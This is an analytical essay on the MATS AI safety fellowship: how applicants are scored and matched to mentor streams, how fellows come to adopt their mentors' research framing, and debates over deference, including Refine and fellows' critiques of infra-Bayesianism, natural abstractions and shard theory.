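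This scoring heavily penalizes applicants who change fields. Even a perfect 10 for technical execution would raise the second total only to 6.95, still below the first. An accomplished researcher from a distant field gets the same credit for research skills as someone with a mediocre record (4.8) in the relevant field.

The score also depended on which streams the applicant chose. The same person could get 7.15 with streams close to their old work and 5.55 with streams far from it. Applicants could name streams of interest in the general application, and the multiplier presumably relied on those choices. That gave people changing fields a reason to name streams close to the work they were trying to leave, although few applicants can have known this.

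MATS chose the weights by judgment and later checked them against mentors' decisions. In MATS's *Are the composite weights right?*, the weights that best predicted which applicants mentors ranked were 0.57 for relevance-adjusted research skills, 0.23 for mathematics and zero for machine learning engineering. They predicted only slightly better than the original weights, and the difference might have been due to chance. Other relevance multipliers hardly improved the predictions either, so MATS concluded the existing ones were about right.

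That conclusion is too generous, because the check shows that mentors also preferred people with relevant experience but didn't measure whether those people went on to do better research. It also covered only applicants who had reached the stream stage, so it couldn't show how mentors would have judged most of the career changers the score had removed. Some people from other fields do get in, including the mathematician accepted by the OpenAI stream, and for January 2027 MATS invited technical researchers without machine learning experience. Still, a career changer would be wise to produce something in the new field before applying, such as a small replication with a clear write-up, so that a reviewer can treat their experience as more than distant.

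The composite was better at identifying weak applications than at choosing among good ones. MATS's *Does the composite score predict stream rankings?* compared Empirical applicants ranked by at least one stream with those ranked by none. Among people who had applied to streams, a randomly chosen ranked applicant had a higher composite than a randomly chosen unranked one about 68% of the time (chance would give 50%). Across all Empirical applicants the figure was 82%, but this partly reflects the cutoff, since people below it normally had no opportunity to impress a mentor.

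MATS's *Did the special-advance pathways add value?* describes a few applicants who got past the cutoff by other routes. MATS advanced 14 people because they scored in the top 10% on a coding test, and streams ranked five of them. Streams ranked none of the 14 people with the lowest composite scores among those who had advanced normally. The groups are tiny, but they suggest that applicants just above and below such a cutoff aren't very different.

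### What mentors select for

Mentors of different kinds of research look for different things. Interpretability mentors preferred strong mathematicians and also gave considerable weight to research skills. Mentors in control and oversight tended to favor software engineering and soft skills. In the streams that evaluate dangerous capabilities, no skill stood out, and applicants with higher soft-skills scores were somewhat less likely to be ranked. These patterns come from MATS's *Per-stream-cluster attribute profiles*. According to its summary, control mentors also strongly marked down mathematical skill, but the table beneath the summary shows a slight preference for it.

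Individual streams varied even more. MATS's *How consistent are streams with the central composite?* compares mentors' rankings of applicants in 25 streams with rankings by composite score. A correlation of 1 would mean the same order, 0 no relation, and −1 the reverse order. The correlations ranged from −0.60 to +0.88, and seven were negative.

Each stream ranked only 5 to 24 people, so no single stream's figure is strong evidence. Two unrelated orderings of five people have a correlation of at least 0.6, positive or negative, about a third of the time. Most of the applicants whom mentors ranked had also cleared the composite cutoff, so their scores differed less, which makes a correlation harder to detect. Even so, the composite was clearly a poor guide to which applicants each mentor would prefer, and applicants shouldn't take a rejection from one stream as a prediction of the next.

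Mentors also seem to prefer people who already share some of the program's outlook. MATS scored applicants on theory of change to gauge how well they fit its mission. MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* reports that streams ranked 15.1% of applicants in the top fifth on this score and 3.8% of those in the bottom fifth. Some of the agreement between fellows and mentors at the end of a program must therefore have existed at the start.

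References from AI safety organizations were more strongly associated with getting ranked than any other type of reference, according to MATS's *10.0 process & design questions*. Streams also ranked 15.2% of people who had applied to MATS before and 6.2% of first-time applicants. MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* attributes most of the gap to the earlier stages, but even among Empirical applicants who reached the stream stage, streams ranked 25.9% of returning applicants and 14.6% of first-timers. Returning applicants may have improved, or those with poor prospects may not have tried again, but in either case an earlier rejection is a bad reason to give up.

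Applications are a limited guide to who will do well. MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* looked at how mentors rated fellows during three earlier programs. Test scores, education, experience and reviewers' scores together explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in those ratings. Each calculation included only 55 to 67 fellows, so these figures are probably too high. MATS attributes the rest of the variation partly to things that happen after admission, such as the fit with the mentor and the choice of project.

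A standard coding test did even worse, with scores that predicted admission across three cohorts but had almost no relationship with mentors' later ratings. Mentors rated only admitted fellows, so the test may still have kept out people who couldn't program. The analysis recommended that MATS give the test less weight. The autumn 2026 applicant described a different kind of coding test, on evaluating the output of language models.

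### How many streams to apply to

In summer 2026 some people applied to one stream and others to more than 20, with these results in MATS's *Does applying to more streams improve an applicant's chances?*:

| Streams applied to | Applicants | Ranked by at least one | Average composite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 219 | 5.5% | 1.29 |
| 3–5 | 246 | 18.7% | 1.37 |
| 6–10 | 292 | 17.5% | 2.07 |
| 11–15 | 142 | 26.8% | 2.32 |
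| 16–20 | 78 | 29.5% | 2.67 |
| More than 20 | 82 | 23.2% | 2.51 |

MATS concluded that strong applicants apply more widely, and that extra applications help only a little once the composite is taken into account. Its own calculation doesn't support this very well. In a model with both factors, the number of streams had a larger coefficient (0.28) than the composite (0.19). The sample size is also puzzling, because it is 1,059 people, while MATS elsewhere counts 804 who reached this stage.

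In the first two rows, people who applied to three to five streams had nearly the same average composite as those who applied to one or two, but were more than three times as likely to be ranked. Some of this difference may be due to applicants' commitment or their tracks, since the composite was designed for Empirical applicants. But applying to more streams probably helps too, because each application is another chance with a mentor whose preferences are hard to predict.

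The case for applying to more than five streams is weaker. People who applied to six to ten did no better than those who applied to three to five, despite having higher composites. Each application also takes time from the others. The autumn 2026 applicant spent well over two hours per stream, wrote about 1,000 words for one they weren't excited about, and now recommends applying to three to five. That seems about right for someone with a week to write and little background in the field. People who can reuse a research proposal they have already thought through could reasonably apply to more. Applying to a shared stream is especially worthwhile because several mentors may consider the application.

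### Who got their first choice

MATS's *Stream–applicant matching* compares the preference lists of the 108 people who accepted offers in summer 2026 with the streams they joined. Forty joined their first choice, 21 their second, 5 their third, and 24 a stream they had ranked lower. The remaining 18 had no listed match, in many cases because they hadn't submitted a preference list.

MATS reports the share who got one of their top three choices as 61% in one place and 73% in another. Both figures count the same 66 people, but the first is out of all 108 who accepted and the second is out of the 90 whose stream was on their list. The 73% figure better measures how well the lists worked for people who used them, because the 61% figure counts everyone whose stream was not on their list as a failure.

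Both figures leave out applicants who got no offer or declined one, so they don't describe applicants in general. People who disliked their match were presumably more likely to decline. Applicants may also have ranked a stream first because they expected to get in, rather than because it was their favorite. Whether that tactic would make sense depends on how MATS turns rankings into offers.

### Why the ranking rules matter

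Take three applicants, A, B and C, and three streams, X, Y and Z, with one place each. Their preferences, from most to least preferred, are:

| Applicant or stream | Preferences |
|---|---|
| A | X, Y, Z |
| B | X, Z, Y |
| C | Y, X, Z |
| X | C, B, A |
| Y | A, C, B |
| Z | Accepts anyone |

One widely used method is deferred acceptance. National Matching Services' *Algorithm & Rankings* explains how the company uses it to place applicants in training programs. Each applicant first tries for the top program on their list. Programs tentatively accept the applicants they like best, but can later drop them for others they prefer. Anyone turned down or dropped tries the next program on their list, until every applicant either holds a place or has reached the end of their list.

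In the example, A and B both try for X, and C tries for Y. X prefers B to A, so it keeps B for now and A moves on to Y. Y prefers A to C and drops C, who then tries X. C is X's favorite, so X drops B. B moves on to Z, which has a free place. The final matches are A with Y, B with Z and C with X.

Now suppose instead that streams permanently fill their places with people who ranked them first, and only then consider second choices. X takes B, and Y takes C. Y then has no place left for A, who ends up in Z. Y prefers A to C, so A would have gotten their second choice instead of their last by pretending that Y was their favorite.

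Under deferred acceptance, A has no reason to misstate their preferences. A can try for X first without hurting their chance at Y, because Y's place isn't final until the process ends. National Matching Services therefore tells applicants to rank programs in their true order of preference, and warns that ranking them by the chance of getting in may lead to a worse result. Applicants can't gain by misreporting when they make the proposals, as they do here, but they sometimes can when programs propose.

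The example also shows why the share of first choices is a poor test of a matching system. Deferred acceptance gives all three applicants their second choice. If first-round places are permanent, two of the three get their first choice, but A and Y would each prefer the other to the partner they got. MATS's 40 first choices out of 108 could therefore result from good or bad matching rules.

MATS doesn't publish its matching algorithm. It says a "final matching process" uses applicants' and mentors' rankings, but doesn't explain how it settles conflicts between them. The summer 2026 process can't have been pure deferred acceptance on the submitted lists, since some fellows joined streams without having a list. Staff may have filled those places by asking people directly.

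Applicants who can't find out the matching rule should still rank honestly. To gain from a tactical list, they would need to know that early choices are final and which streams are likely to want them, and mentors' rankings vary so much that it is very hard to guess which streams those are. They should also leave out any stream they wouldn't join. MATS could easily remove the uncertainty by publishing a paragraph on its method, and there is no obvious reason for it not to.

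### Programs that choose in a different order

Applicants rank mentors they have never met, and better matching rules wouldn't change that. Other programs change when people choose or what they choose.

SPAR lists individual projects, each under a named mentor. In its spring 2026 list, Katja Grace of AI Impacts offered a project on data from four surveys of AI experts. Unlike many MATS applicants, SPAR applicants know what the work will be before they apply, but they commit to a narrower piece of research. Astra pairs fellows with senior mentors and takes separate applications for its empirical stream and its strategy and governance stream. Constellation's *Astra Fellowship Empirical Stream* uses "stream" to mean a whole area of research with many mentors, which is closer to what MATS calls a track.

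Anthropic admits people to its own fellowship before matching them with a mentor, which the 2026 cohorts do through "a project selection & mentor matching process". For the first cohort, Anthropic scheduled matching for March 2025, the month fellows were due to begin. Applicants for the January 2027 cohort choose from five broad tracks, including AI safety and AI security, according to USC Viterbi's *Apply Today Anthropic Fellows Program* (2026).

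The Anthropic stream within MATS matches fellows with mentors after they arrive, through opening pitches and a trial week. The Alignment Research Center does something similar on a smaller scale. According to MATS's *Autumn 2026*, the center pairs each fellow with the mentor who best suits their skills and interests, and some fellows work with more than one. In both programs, fellows must commit to the institution before they know who will supervise them.

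Nanda does the most to test applicants on the work itself. For the winter 2026 cohort, *Neel Nanda MATS applications open due Aug 29* asked applicants to spend about 12 hours, and at most 20, on an interpretability problem of their choice. They could take up to two more hours to write a summary. Nanda was looking for a clear hypothesis with evidence for and against it, and said the ideal application would teach him something new. He also strongly recommended using language models, because he wanted to see how people would perform with the tools they would actually use.

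About 32 applicants then joined a paid five-week online phase. They spent three weeks part-time on reading and small projects, and two weeks full-time on a research sprint in pairs. Nanda admitted about eight to the 12-week program, largely based on their sprint results. He planned the same five-week phase, again for about 32 people, for summer 2026, according to DMANET's *Neel Nanda's MATS Summer 2026 Applications Open!* (2025).

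This method seems to find people whom a résumé review would miss. Five of Nanda's eight fellows in summer 2025 had little interpretability experience beforehand. In the summer 2026 round, 23 of his trainees also went through MATS's central review, which rejected 14 of them. Streams still ranked eight of those 14, almost the same proportion as among the nine who passed. Many of these rankings probably came from Nanda's own process, so they don't prove that the central review was wrong. They do show that a mentor who has watched applicants work may choose very differently from a reviewer who has read about their background.

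The trial also lets trainees find out whether they like the research, and how Nanda thinks about it, before they commit to three months. The initial task takes 12 to 20 hours, no more than the autumn 2026 applicant spent writing to nine streams, and those who do it finish with a piece of research.

The five-week phase has greater drawbacks. About three-quarters of participants don't advance, and Nanda warns that some find the competition very stressful. Because participants do the sprint in pairs, their results also depend partly on their partners, as Bailey discovered. The format is difficult for anyone with a full-time job, and most MATS mentors probably couldn't spare the time to run it. Nanda has tried to make the phase useful to the people he turns away. In summer 2025, five of them found other MATS mentors as a result of taking part, and he helped eight to ten write papers based on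 their sprints.

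## How quickly fellows take on their mentor's framing

MATS has asked its fellows about their mentors, skills and career obstacles, but its reviews of the summer 2023 and winter 2023–24 cohorts and its later alumni survey don't directly measure how far or how quickly fellows adopt a mentor's framing. The indirect evidence suggests that many fellows take on the mentor's problem in the first week or two, and that most can write out a threat model and theory of change for it after about a month. It doesn't show whether or when they come to believe what they have written.

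### What it means to adopt a framing

A fellow who joins Nanda's stream might start calling their test a "proxy task", as Nanda's team does, and spend their days looking for signs of deception in a current model. They might come to think that a model that behaves well only in tests is one of the most serious dangers. They might also agree with Nanda that modest projects with a clear test will do more to address that danger than trying to reverse-engineer whole networks.

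An observer could check separately whether a fellow has adopted the mentor's vocabulary, problem, threat model, and view of what will work. A fellow can adopt only the problem in a single meeting, by accepting a project the mentor offers, perhaps because they like the technique or want a paper. A commenter on MATS's summer 2023 review pointed out that a fellow might produce excellent work from ready-made projects without learning to form new ideas or choose between directions. One fellow in the next cohort told MATS that one of their two mentors just wanted to code and not think about "the high level". That fellow could have worked on the mentor's problem for ten weeks and learned little about why it mattered.

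Vocabulary probably comes next, since fellows can pick it up from papers. It is also the least informative sign of a mentor's influence, because most of a mentor's terms are used across the subfield. Beliefs about threats and solutions will probably take the longest to change, at least for a fellow who weighs them against alternatives.

### From selection to the final presentation

Fellows already agree with their mentors to some extent before they arrive because of how mentors select them, and they may also start learning the mentor's approach early. In June 2023, MATS ran a month of remote training built around a general alignment course. About a quarter of fellows attended none of the four discussion groups, and only about 15% attended all of them. MATS thought this was probably because many mentors had set their own reading lists, and some had explicitly told fellows to give the general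 course lower priority. These fellows had a month of their mentor's reading before in-person work began.

Nanda's fellows had even more preparation the following winter. According to MATS, their online phase included sessions in which Nanda did research live, and a discussion group on whether mechanistic interpretability is useful at all. The pairs he accepted then continued their sprint projects in Berkeley, so they were working on an interpretability problem on their first day there.

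Elsewhere, fellows settle on a problem in the opening weeks. In a MATS survey of its summer 2023 cohort, about a quarter of fellows said they had "total creative control" over their research direction. Another quarter took their problem more or less directly from the mentor, by picking from a list or receiving an assignment, and the remaining half were somewhere in between.

The first written evidence of a fellow's threat model is the Research Plan, submitted about a month in. In summer 2024, the program began on June 17 and the plan was due on July 19, the end of the fifth week. Fellows the previous winter reported getting a median of two hours a week of their mentor's time, which would add up to about ten hours by that deadline. That is enough to hear the case for an agenda, but most of what a fellow knows about it by week five must come from reading, doing the work and other people.

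MATS's *Research Plan* (2024) required fellows to write two to five pages, which MATS expected to take five to eight hours. Fellows had to describe a threat model and theory of change, list ways the project might fail, and justify choosing it "in consultation with your mentor". The grading rubric gave 20 points for the threat model, 40 for the theory of change and 40 for the planned work. Graders looked for clear reasoning and stated assumptions.

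The plan is poor evidence of what fellows believe. Fellows had to describe a plausible threat model, not necessarily the one that worried them most. MATS told them to assume that their mentor would read the plan and consider it when evaluating them. The mentor's evaluation was the main factor in whether they could continue to the extension. MATS also wanted fellows to practice explaining their research in a way that appeals to funders. Few people in that position would write that they find their mentor's theory of change unconvincing. Teams could submit a joint plan, which might hide disagreements among members. The instructions also came with a list of well-known papers on AI threat models, so two fellows in different streams could produce similar text without having learned it from either mentor.

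Plan scores from summer 2023 are weak evidence that fellows learn what to do before they learn why. Fellows lost the most points on the threat model and theory of change and did better on the planned research. But MATS adds that some fellows neglected the assignment, and some mentors encouraged them to put research first. The gap had mostly closed by the next cohort, when the median scores were 15 out of 20 for the threat model and 32 out of 40 for each of the other parts. MATS had by then added workshops on theories of change and on writing the plan, so the earlier gap may have reflected a lack of practice at writing such documents.

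MATS's *D6 — Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?* (2026) found weak correlations between plan scores and mentors' evaluations in three later cohorts (+0.23, +0.11 and +0.06, based on 72 to 98 fellows each). A high score therefore doesn't show that the mentor thought well of the fellow, either. MATS suggests that the plans may measure something mentors don't much value, or that the scores are mostly noise.

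Mentors' evaluations can't replace the missing measure. They cover domain skill, research execution, AI safety knowledge and mission alignment (MATS, *D5 — Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?*, 2026). A fellow could score highly on all four while thinking the mentor's agenda was a mistake.

The final presentation is the last chance to observe a fellow's framing during the main program. In summer 2023 and the following winter, the audience graded talks out of 100, with 50 points for what the fellow did, 30 for why and 20 for style. The average score was 86 both times. By this stage a fellow has explained the project to many people and can probably do so fluently in the mentor's terms. But a good presentation includes a good reason for the project, whether or not the speaker privately believes it.

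### What fellows say about their mentors

In summer 2023, when MATS had 60 fellows and 15 mentors, 61% of fellows said at least half of the program's value came from their mentor. MATS doesn't say in its summary how many people answered. The figure shows that mentors mattered to most fellows, but a mentor can be valuable without changing a fellow's mind. One fellow who attributed 50% of the value to their mentor mentioned advice on direction, but also access to more models, a larger computing budget and introductions to collaborators.

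Another fellow, who put it at 70%, came closer to saying they had taken on their mentor's framing. They said the mentor had passed on "a lot of his thought processes" and believed they would otherwise have worked on far less promising things. But they made that judgment after eight weeks with him, perhaps by standards they had learned from him. The percentages are also rough, since MATS prints nearly the same sentence of praise next to both 65% and 40%, presumably from two fellows with the same mentor.

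MATS found that fellows who credited a smaller share of the program's value to their mentor were more likely to report getting better at developing theories of change. This held after MATS controlled for how highly they rated the mentor. MATS took this as a sign that coaching and other parts of the program had helped with the skill. That seems plausible, but the shares have to add up to 100%, so anyone who learned a lot from a coach would credit the mentor with less. The finding is still a reason to doubt that fellows get their theories of change entirely from mentors.

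In winter 2023–24, MATS surveyed a cohort of 63 fellows at the start and end of the program about "the obstacles between you and a successful AI safety research career". The obstacles that declined most were lack of mentorship, collaborators, experience with a specific alignment agenda, and experience writing grant proposals. After ten weeks, many more fellows felt they had worked within an agenda. This is good evidence that they had taken on a problem, and some evidence that they knew the vocabulary. But a fellow who had tried an agenda and decided it was hopeless could also have stopped listing inexperience as an obstacle.

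Fellows in that cohort rated their theories of change 1.25 points higher at the end, on a ten-point scale. A 10 meant having a strong understanding of what drives AI development and a research direction based on a well-developed theory of change. A fellow who had copied the whole theory from a mentor could honestly choose the same number as one who had worked it out alone.

MATS asked fellows to rate the breadth of their knowledge. It defined the top score as being able to pass an "Ideological Turing Test" for any major alignment organization, meaning that a researcher there would consider the fellow fluent in its agenda. A fellow could pass without agreeing with that agenda. On average, fellows thought they had improved by 1.75 points in summer 2023 and slightly more the following winter, so they didn't generally feel that their first stream had narrowed their knowledge, but nobody gave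 them the test. Two summer 2023 fellows rated themselves a point lower at the end. A former fellow who commented on MATS's review found this believable, because the program had made them concentrate on a few areas and read less about the rest of the field.

One of the 72 alumni who answered MATS's 2024 survey said the most valuable part of the program was "rapidly internalizing the world-models of experienced alignment researchers", mostly through mentors but also through contact with other experienced people. This is about the strongest testimony that fellows adopt their mentors' framing quickly. However, the alumnus's example was their understanding of the transformer, the design behind most language models, and learning that from an expert is different from learning which risks to worry about.

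Another respondent valued getting a better picture of the field and described this as "an osmosis process and hard to attribute to specific people". They mentioned seminars, peers, other mentors and conversations at parties. If this is typical, a fellow may end up agreeing with their mentor partly because both spend time in the same small community. MATS selected both comments for publication, and neither respondent said when the change happened.

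### Why a fellow might agree at the end

A fellow who shares the mentor's threat model at the end of the program may have held it before applying, been persuaded after considering the mentor's reasons, or deferred to the mentor.

Prior agreement probably explains much of why fellows share their mentor's framing, and switching mentors could add to that agreement. In summer 2023 a few fellows switched to a mentor who suited them better, so a survey at the end would show them agreeing with the mentor they had moved to. Prior agreement can also be deference that began before the fellowship, for example in an applicant who has read one researcher's posts for years without ever looking for a good rebuttal.

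Persuasion and deference are harder to separate, because either would move a fellow's views toward the mentor's during the program. Some fellows who aren't persuaded may also appear to agree out of politeness. MATS found that some fellows were reluctant to reveal problems to a mentor who would be evaluating them, and doubts about the agenda are probably at least as awkward to raise.

### A study that could separate the explanations

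MATS could study this with a fairly small addition to the surveys it already runs. Applicants would answer questions before matching, and MATS would promise that neither mentors nor selection staff would see individual answers. Applicants who become fellows would answer again at week four, before writing the Research Plan, then at the end of the program and a year later. Mentors would answer the same questions each time, because their views change too.

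The questions should cover threat models and solutions separately. People could estimate the probability of several kinds of AI disaster, divide an imaginary $100 million among research agendas, and predict the results of experiments that haven't been run. To study vocabulary, researchers could compare each fellow's writing with the mentor's papers and with papers by other mentors in the same subfield, which would help distinguish the mentor's own terms from shared ones. Project records already show who is working on the mentor's problem.

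The comparison group would be applicants who narrowly missed the same stream, whom MATS can identify because each stream already ranks its applicants. Some will have joined another stream, where they get the same seminars, housing and parties but a different mentor. Comparing them with fellows in the original stream would help to isolate the mentor's influence. Applicants who got no offer would show how views change outside the program.

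Here is an invented example. On questions with answers from 0 to 100, fellows start an average of 30 points from their mentor's answers and finish 18 points away. The near misses start 32 points away and finish 27 away. The estimated effect of joining the stream is

(30 − 18) − (32 − 27) = 12 − 5 = 7 points.

A survey of fellows alone would have given a figure of 12 points, but 5 of those came from something that affected both groups, such as the release of a surprising new model.

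This calculation would separate prior agreement from change, but not persuasion from deference. For that, the researchers would also have to ask for reasons:

| Explanation | Before matching | By the end of the program | A year later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already agreed | Close to the mentor | Little more movement than among near misses | Probably still close |
| Persuaded | Further away | Closer, and able to answer objections | Changes when the evidence does |
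| Deferred | Further away | Closer, but with weak or borrowed reasons | Fades, or follows a new mentor |

To test whether fellows have been persuaded by their mentor or are deferring, researchers could ask them to write down the best objection to a view they now share with the mentor and what evidence would change their mind. Graders would score the answers without knowing which came from fellows. Since a fellow can memorize a mentor's replies to common objections, researchers could also ask a question the two have never discussed, showing the fellow the mentor's answer first and the reasons a day later. A fellow who moves toward the mentor's answer as soon as they see it is deferring on that question, while one who moves only after reading the reasons has probably been persuaded by them. Most people would presumably do some of each.

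Even if all 126 people with offers and all 63 on the waiting list in summer 2026 had taken part, and individual changes had a standard deviation of 15 points, the study would have measured the effect only to within about 5 points either way. That is barely enough to detect the 7 points in the example, and rejected applicants have little reason to keep answering surveys, so MATS would need to pay them and combine several cohorts. Single streams are far too small to compare with each other.

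Nanda's stream is a partial exception because many candidates go through its training phase but don't reach the main program. MATS reports that 30 people entered the training phase in winter 2023–24 and 10 went on to the main program. But by then all 30 had learned a good deal about how Nanda thinks, so the first survey would have to come before the training. A comparison that began after the training would show only what the main program added, and if fellows adopt a framing as quickly as the alumnus's "rapidly" implies, much of the change would already have happened in both groups.

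Because of the extension, some fellows would have only just left their mentor's supervision when they took the survey a year later. The researchers would have to record when each fellow last worked with the mentor, and perhaps survey them again a year after that.

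## How to learn a mentor's views without deferring to them

By 2023, critics of AI safety training programs worried that the field was growing too quickly and that newcomers would bring in too many views that were naive or copied from somebody senior. MATS replied that it told fellows to "download but don't defer" when learning how their mentors saw the problem. This means a fellow should understand the mentor's view well enough to use it, then judge it for themselves.

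### How much deference is too much

Ryan Kidd explained the slogan by describing two ways the field could go wrong. Newcomers who never absorb what experts know become overconfident and repeat basic mistakes. If they absorb it but never question it, the field gets stuck with its existing agendas. MATS tried to prevent the first by selecting fellows who could learn quickly from a mentor, and the second by having them examine their assumptions and argue with their peers.

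In *Parallelizing AI alignment research*, Kidd (2023) gave several reasons why researchers need to "own" a threat model. Alignment has few established facts to check one's work against, except possibly in interpretability. Many projects that are ready to start could also make AI more capable, so someone has to weigh the benefits against the harm. And when a new kind of AI appears, the threats change, and a researcher who has only adopted someone else's conclusion won't know how to revise it.

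Kidd was mainly thinking of research leads, the people who set a project's direction, because he thought they were in shortest supply in the field. He considered engineers and other contributors easier to train or hire. A fellow who hopes to run experiments on someone else's team can therefore defer more, but still has to decide which team to join.

One commenter thought MATS had the emphasis wrong and argued that, if the field is making any progress, beginners should at first expect to learn from experienced people and defer to them. In their view, naive views spread partly because beginners pick up research skills and taste from each other instead. The commenter wanted more mentors who were willing to teach and who didn't see deference as bad.

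This directly challenges one of MATS's safeguards. MATS had said that fellows spent far more time with peers than with mentors, and that this encouraged them to examine assumptions. But time with peers could equally help fellows spread each other's mistakes. Kidd answered that MATS generally didn't accept fellows without a mentor, because mentors' accumulated knowledge is so useful to beginners. He and the commenter both wanted fellows to learn from the mentor first, and disagreed mostly about how soon they should start to question what they learn.

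How much a fellow should defer probably depends on the subject. If a mentor gives bad advice about setting up an experiment, the fellow will often find out within days, so deferring does little harm. If the mentor is wrong about which risks matter, the fellow is unlikely to find out during a 12-week program and may spend years on the wrong problem. It makes sense to defer on methods at first, but to start examining the mentor's threat model right away.

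### Would philosophy of science help?

Fellows can't examine an agenda's assumptions very well if nobody has taught them how. Leventov (2023), in *An open letter to SERI MATS program organisers*, argued that alignment researchers, especially independent ones, need to be exceptionally good at philosophy of science, which includes the study of what counts as good evidence and a good explanation. The field has no agreed paradigm, or shared set of theories and methods, for judging whether they are making progress. Alignment work also involves ethical questions, and researchers outside the AI companies usually have fewer chances to learn by trial and error.

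Leventov wrote that university students mostly pick up scientific judgment from their supervisors by "osmosis". He thought this depended too much on the supervisor's own judgment even over several years, and that a fellowship of a few months made the problem worse, so he wanted MATS to teach scientific judgment in seminars. The closest things he found in the previous cohort's program were a debate about how much to invest in interpretability and a session on technical writing. Leon Lang, a fellow in that cohort, has also said that good research taste probably often takes years of mentoring, and that PhD programs offer this but MATS doesn't.

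Another reader disagreed with Leventov's letter, which advised most aspiring alignment researchers to spend less time on machine learning courses and more on cognitive science. The reader replied that engineers learn to think concretely about complex systems, and that quick experiments make it harder to stay wrong. The reader also objected that Leventov was asking MATS to change its program because of opinions its organizers probably didn't share. Leventov conceded that philosophy of science matters less to someone who joins a team with a clear agenda, particularly at an AI company.

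His own advice also shows how easily a seminar on scientific method can become one on the teacher's opinions about AI, which could leave fellows deferring to the teacher as well as the mentor. He thought newcomers paid far too much attention to large language models, and cited the AI researcher Yann LeCun's prediction that nobody would use the standard type within five years. More than three years later, much of alignment research still consists of experiments on language models.

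MATS answered that it already trained fellows in breadth (surveying the literature), depth (testing hypotheses) and originality (working backward from a threat model to a project). The previous cohort had also received individual support and workshops on research strategy. Leventov replied that MATS seemed to be doing most of what he had suggested, though he couldn't have known that from outside. He still wanted guest lectures on the philosophy of cognitive science. Neither side had evidence that this kind of teaching makes fellows better at judging an agenda.

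### Refine's attempt to do without mentors

In 2022, the AI company Conjecture ran an alignment research incubator, Refine, that was designed to involve much less deference. Adam Shimi, who led it, wanted participants to create radically different agendas of their own. They didn't have individual mentors, although Shimi gave them feedback. Before publishing ideas, they spent a week on readings and exercises about how science makes progress, which is close to what Leventov later recommended.

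Shimi reported in Conjecture's *What I Learned Running Refine* (2022) that none of the five participants met his target. Two were pursuing their own ideas, but these weren't radically different from existing approaches. One was still developing an agenda, one had found a neglected way to help the field grow, and one felt they needed more training before working on alignment. Still, all five said they would highly recommend the program. Several alignment researchers also told Shimi that participants had finished with a deep understanding of the problem, though some of them had worked in alignment before they arrived.

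Shimi blamed the result partly on how he had run the program. He had advertised in the usual online communities and so attracted similar people. Most participants scored well on the traits that independent research requires, but he thought each needed to improve in at least one. He also thought he should have started with an overview of existing research and exercises in finding holes in it.

Shimi eventually doubted the goal of training people to find new directions, because it leaves the hardest question, what would solve alignment, to the next generation. He had a plan for working on that question himself, so Conjecture didn't schedule another cohort. He also shared some ideas with MATS's organizers, including a reading list on the history of science to show how messy progress usually is.

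Another observer thought Shimi's score was too harsh, since even an excellent program should be expected to produce very few new agendas, and Refine was too short to produce many. Refine had only five participants and no comparison group, so we can't tell from it whether mentors make people more or less original. But Shimi set out to encourage unorthodox thinkers and concluded that they needed more exposure to existing work at the start, which lends some support to the commenter who wanted beginners to defer first.

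### Do fellows criticize their mentors?

Kidd's memo says that MATS fellows had usefully criticized their mentors' agendas, and links to three examples from theoretical research. The critics' relationships with the mentors vary more than the memo suggests.

The best example concerns infra-Bayesianism, Vanessa Kosoy's mathematical theory of how an agent can learn when none of its hypotheses fully describes the world. Ordinary learning theory gives few guarantees in that situation. An agent may do well in every world it considers possible and still have a flaw, such as choosing a bad action whenever its observations follow a particular pattern. The flaw barely lowers the agent's expected performance, because all its hypotheses make the pattern very unlikely, but the pattern might be common in the real world. Kosoy's agents use hypotheses that leave some of the world unspecified, and they plan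 for the worst case each hypothesis allows.

David Matolcsi studied Kosoy's theory, infra-Bayesianism, as a MATS fellow. She was almost certainly his mentor, since he calls research on it "our work". In *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* (Matolcsi, 2023), he concluded that the guarantees anyone could then prove for infra-Bayesian agents were "pretty weak", but that the theory might still bring researchers closer to solving the problem.

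Matolcsi explained his wider doubts in a companion post, *A mostly critical review of infra-Bayesianism*. When readers asked about the theory, he often gave Kosoy's answer next to his own. Kosoy expected the theory to provide useful insights into real AI systems, which might roughly approximate its ideal agents. Matolcsi was doubtful, partly because he thought the agents' hypotheses would still need an unrealistic amount of detail. He had clearly done what Kidd recommends, because he could give his mentor's view fairly and say where he disagreed.

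Kosoy has acknowledged one of the problems that worried Matolcsi. An extension of her theory contains a principle that seems to conflict with ordinary human preferences. Reviewing her earlier work, she called this the strongest objection and said every solution she knew meant accepting something philosophically strange. She still considered the extension her best guess on the question it addresses. She wasn't replying to Matolcsi, but the two evidently agreed about a weak point and drew different conclusions from it.

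The second critique Kidd links to is about natural abstractions, John Wentworth's hypothesis that very different minds learn to describe the world using similar concepts. Before publishing *Natural Abstractions*, Chan, Lang and Jenner (2023) checked their understanding with Wentworth in person and sent him a draft. They pointed out that his theorems applied to infinite systems, while real systems are finite. They also worried that nobody had run a major test of the hypothesis almost two years after he announced the project.

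Wentworth answered each of their objections. He completely agreed about infinite systems and admitted he had been overexcited when he made one of his claims. He disagreed that he should be more precise, because he didn't want to formalize ideas before he knew the right way to do it. When the authors replied that most of the work on finite systems still lay ahead, he conceded that it had been harder than he expected and that their instincts might be better than his.

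Lang was a MATS fellow that winter, but it is unclear whether Wentworth was his mentor or whether the three wrote the critique as part of the program. One of the three later stood by their criticisms but was less sure the post had had much impact.

For shard theory, Kidd links to a comment under *Disentangling Shard Theory into Atomic Claims* (Lang, 2023). According to the theory, training gives people and AI systems their values by strengthening whatever patterns of thought led to reward in particular situations. Lang divided the theory into ten claims. He agreed with two, tentatively agreed with two, and neither agreed nor disagreed with the other six, though his scale had no mark for disagreement. Alex Turner, one of the theory's main proponents, had given him feedback on an early draft. Lang names his MATS cohort in the post, but not his mentor.

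Kidd could also have used the origins of shard theory as an example. Udell (2022) wrote an overview of the theory, *Shard Theory*, as part of "Team Shard", which did its research in MATS under Wentworth. Wentworth's own agenda was natural abstractions, a substantially different set of ideas. This may be better evidence of independence than Lang's critique, since the fellows spent the program working on different ideas from their mentor's instead of commenting on his.

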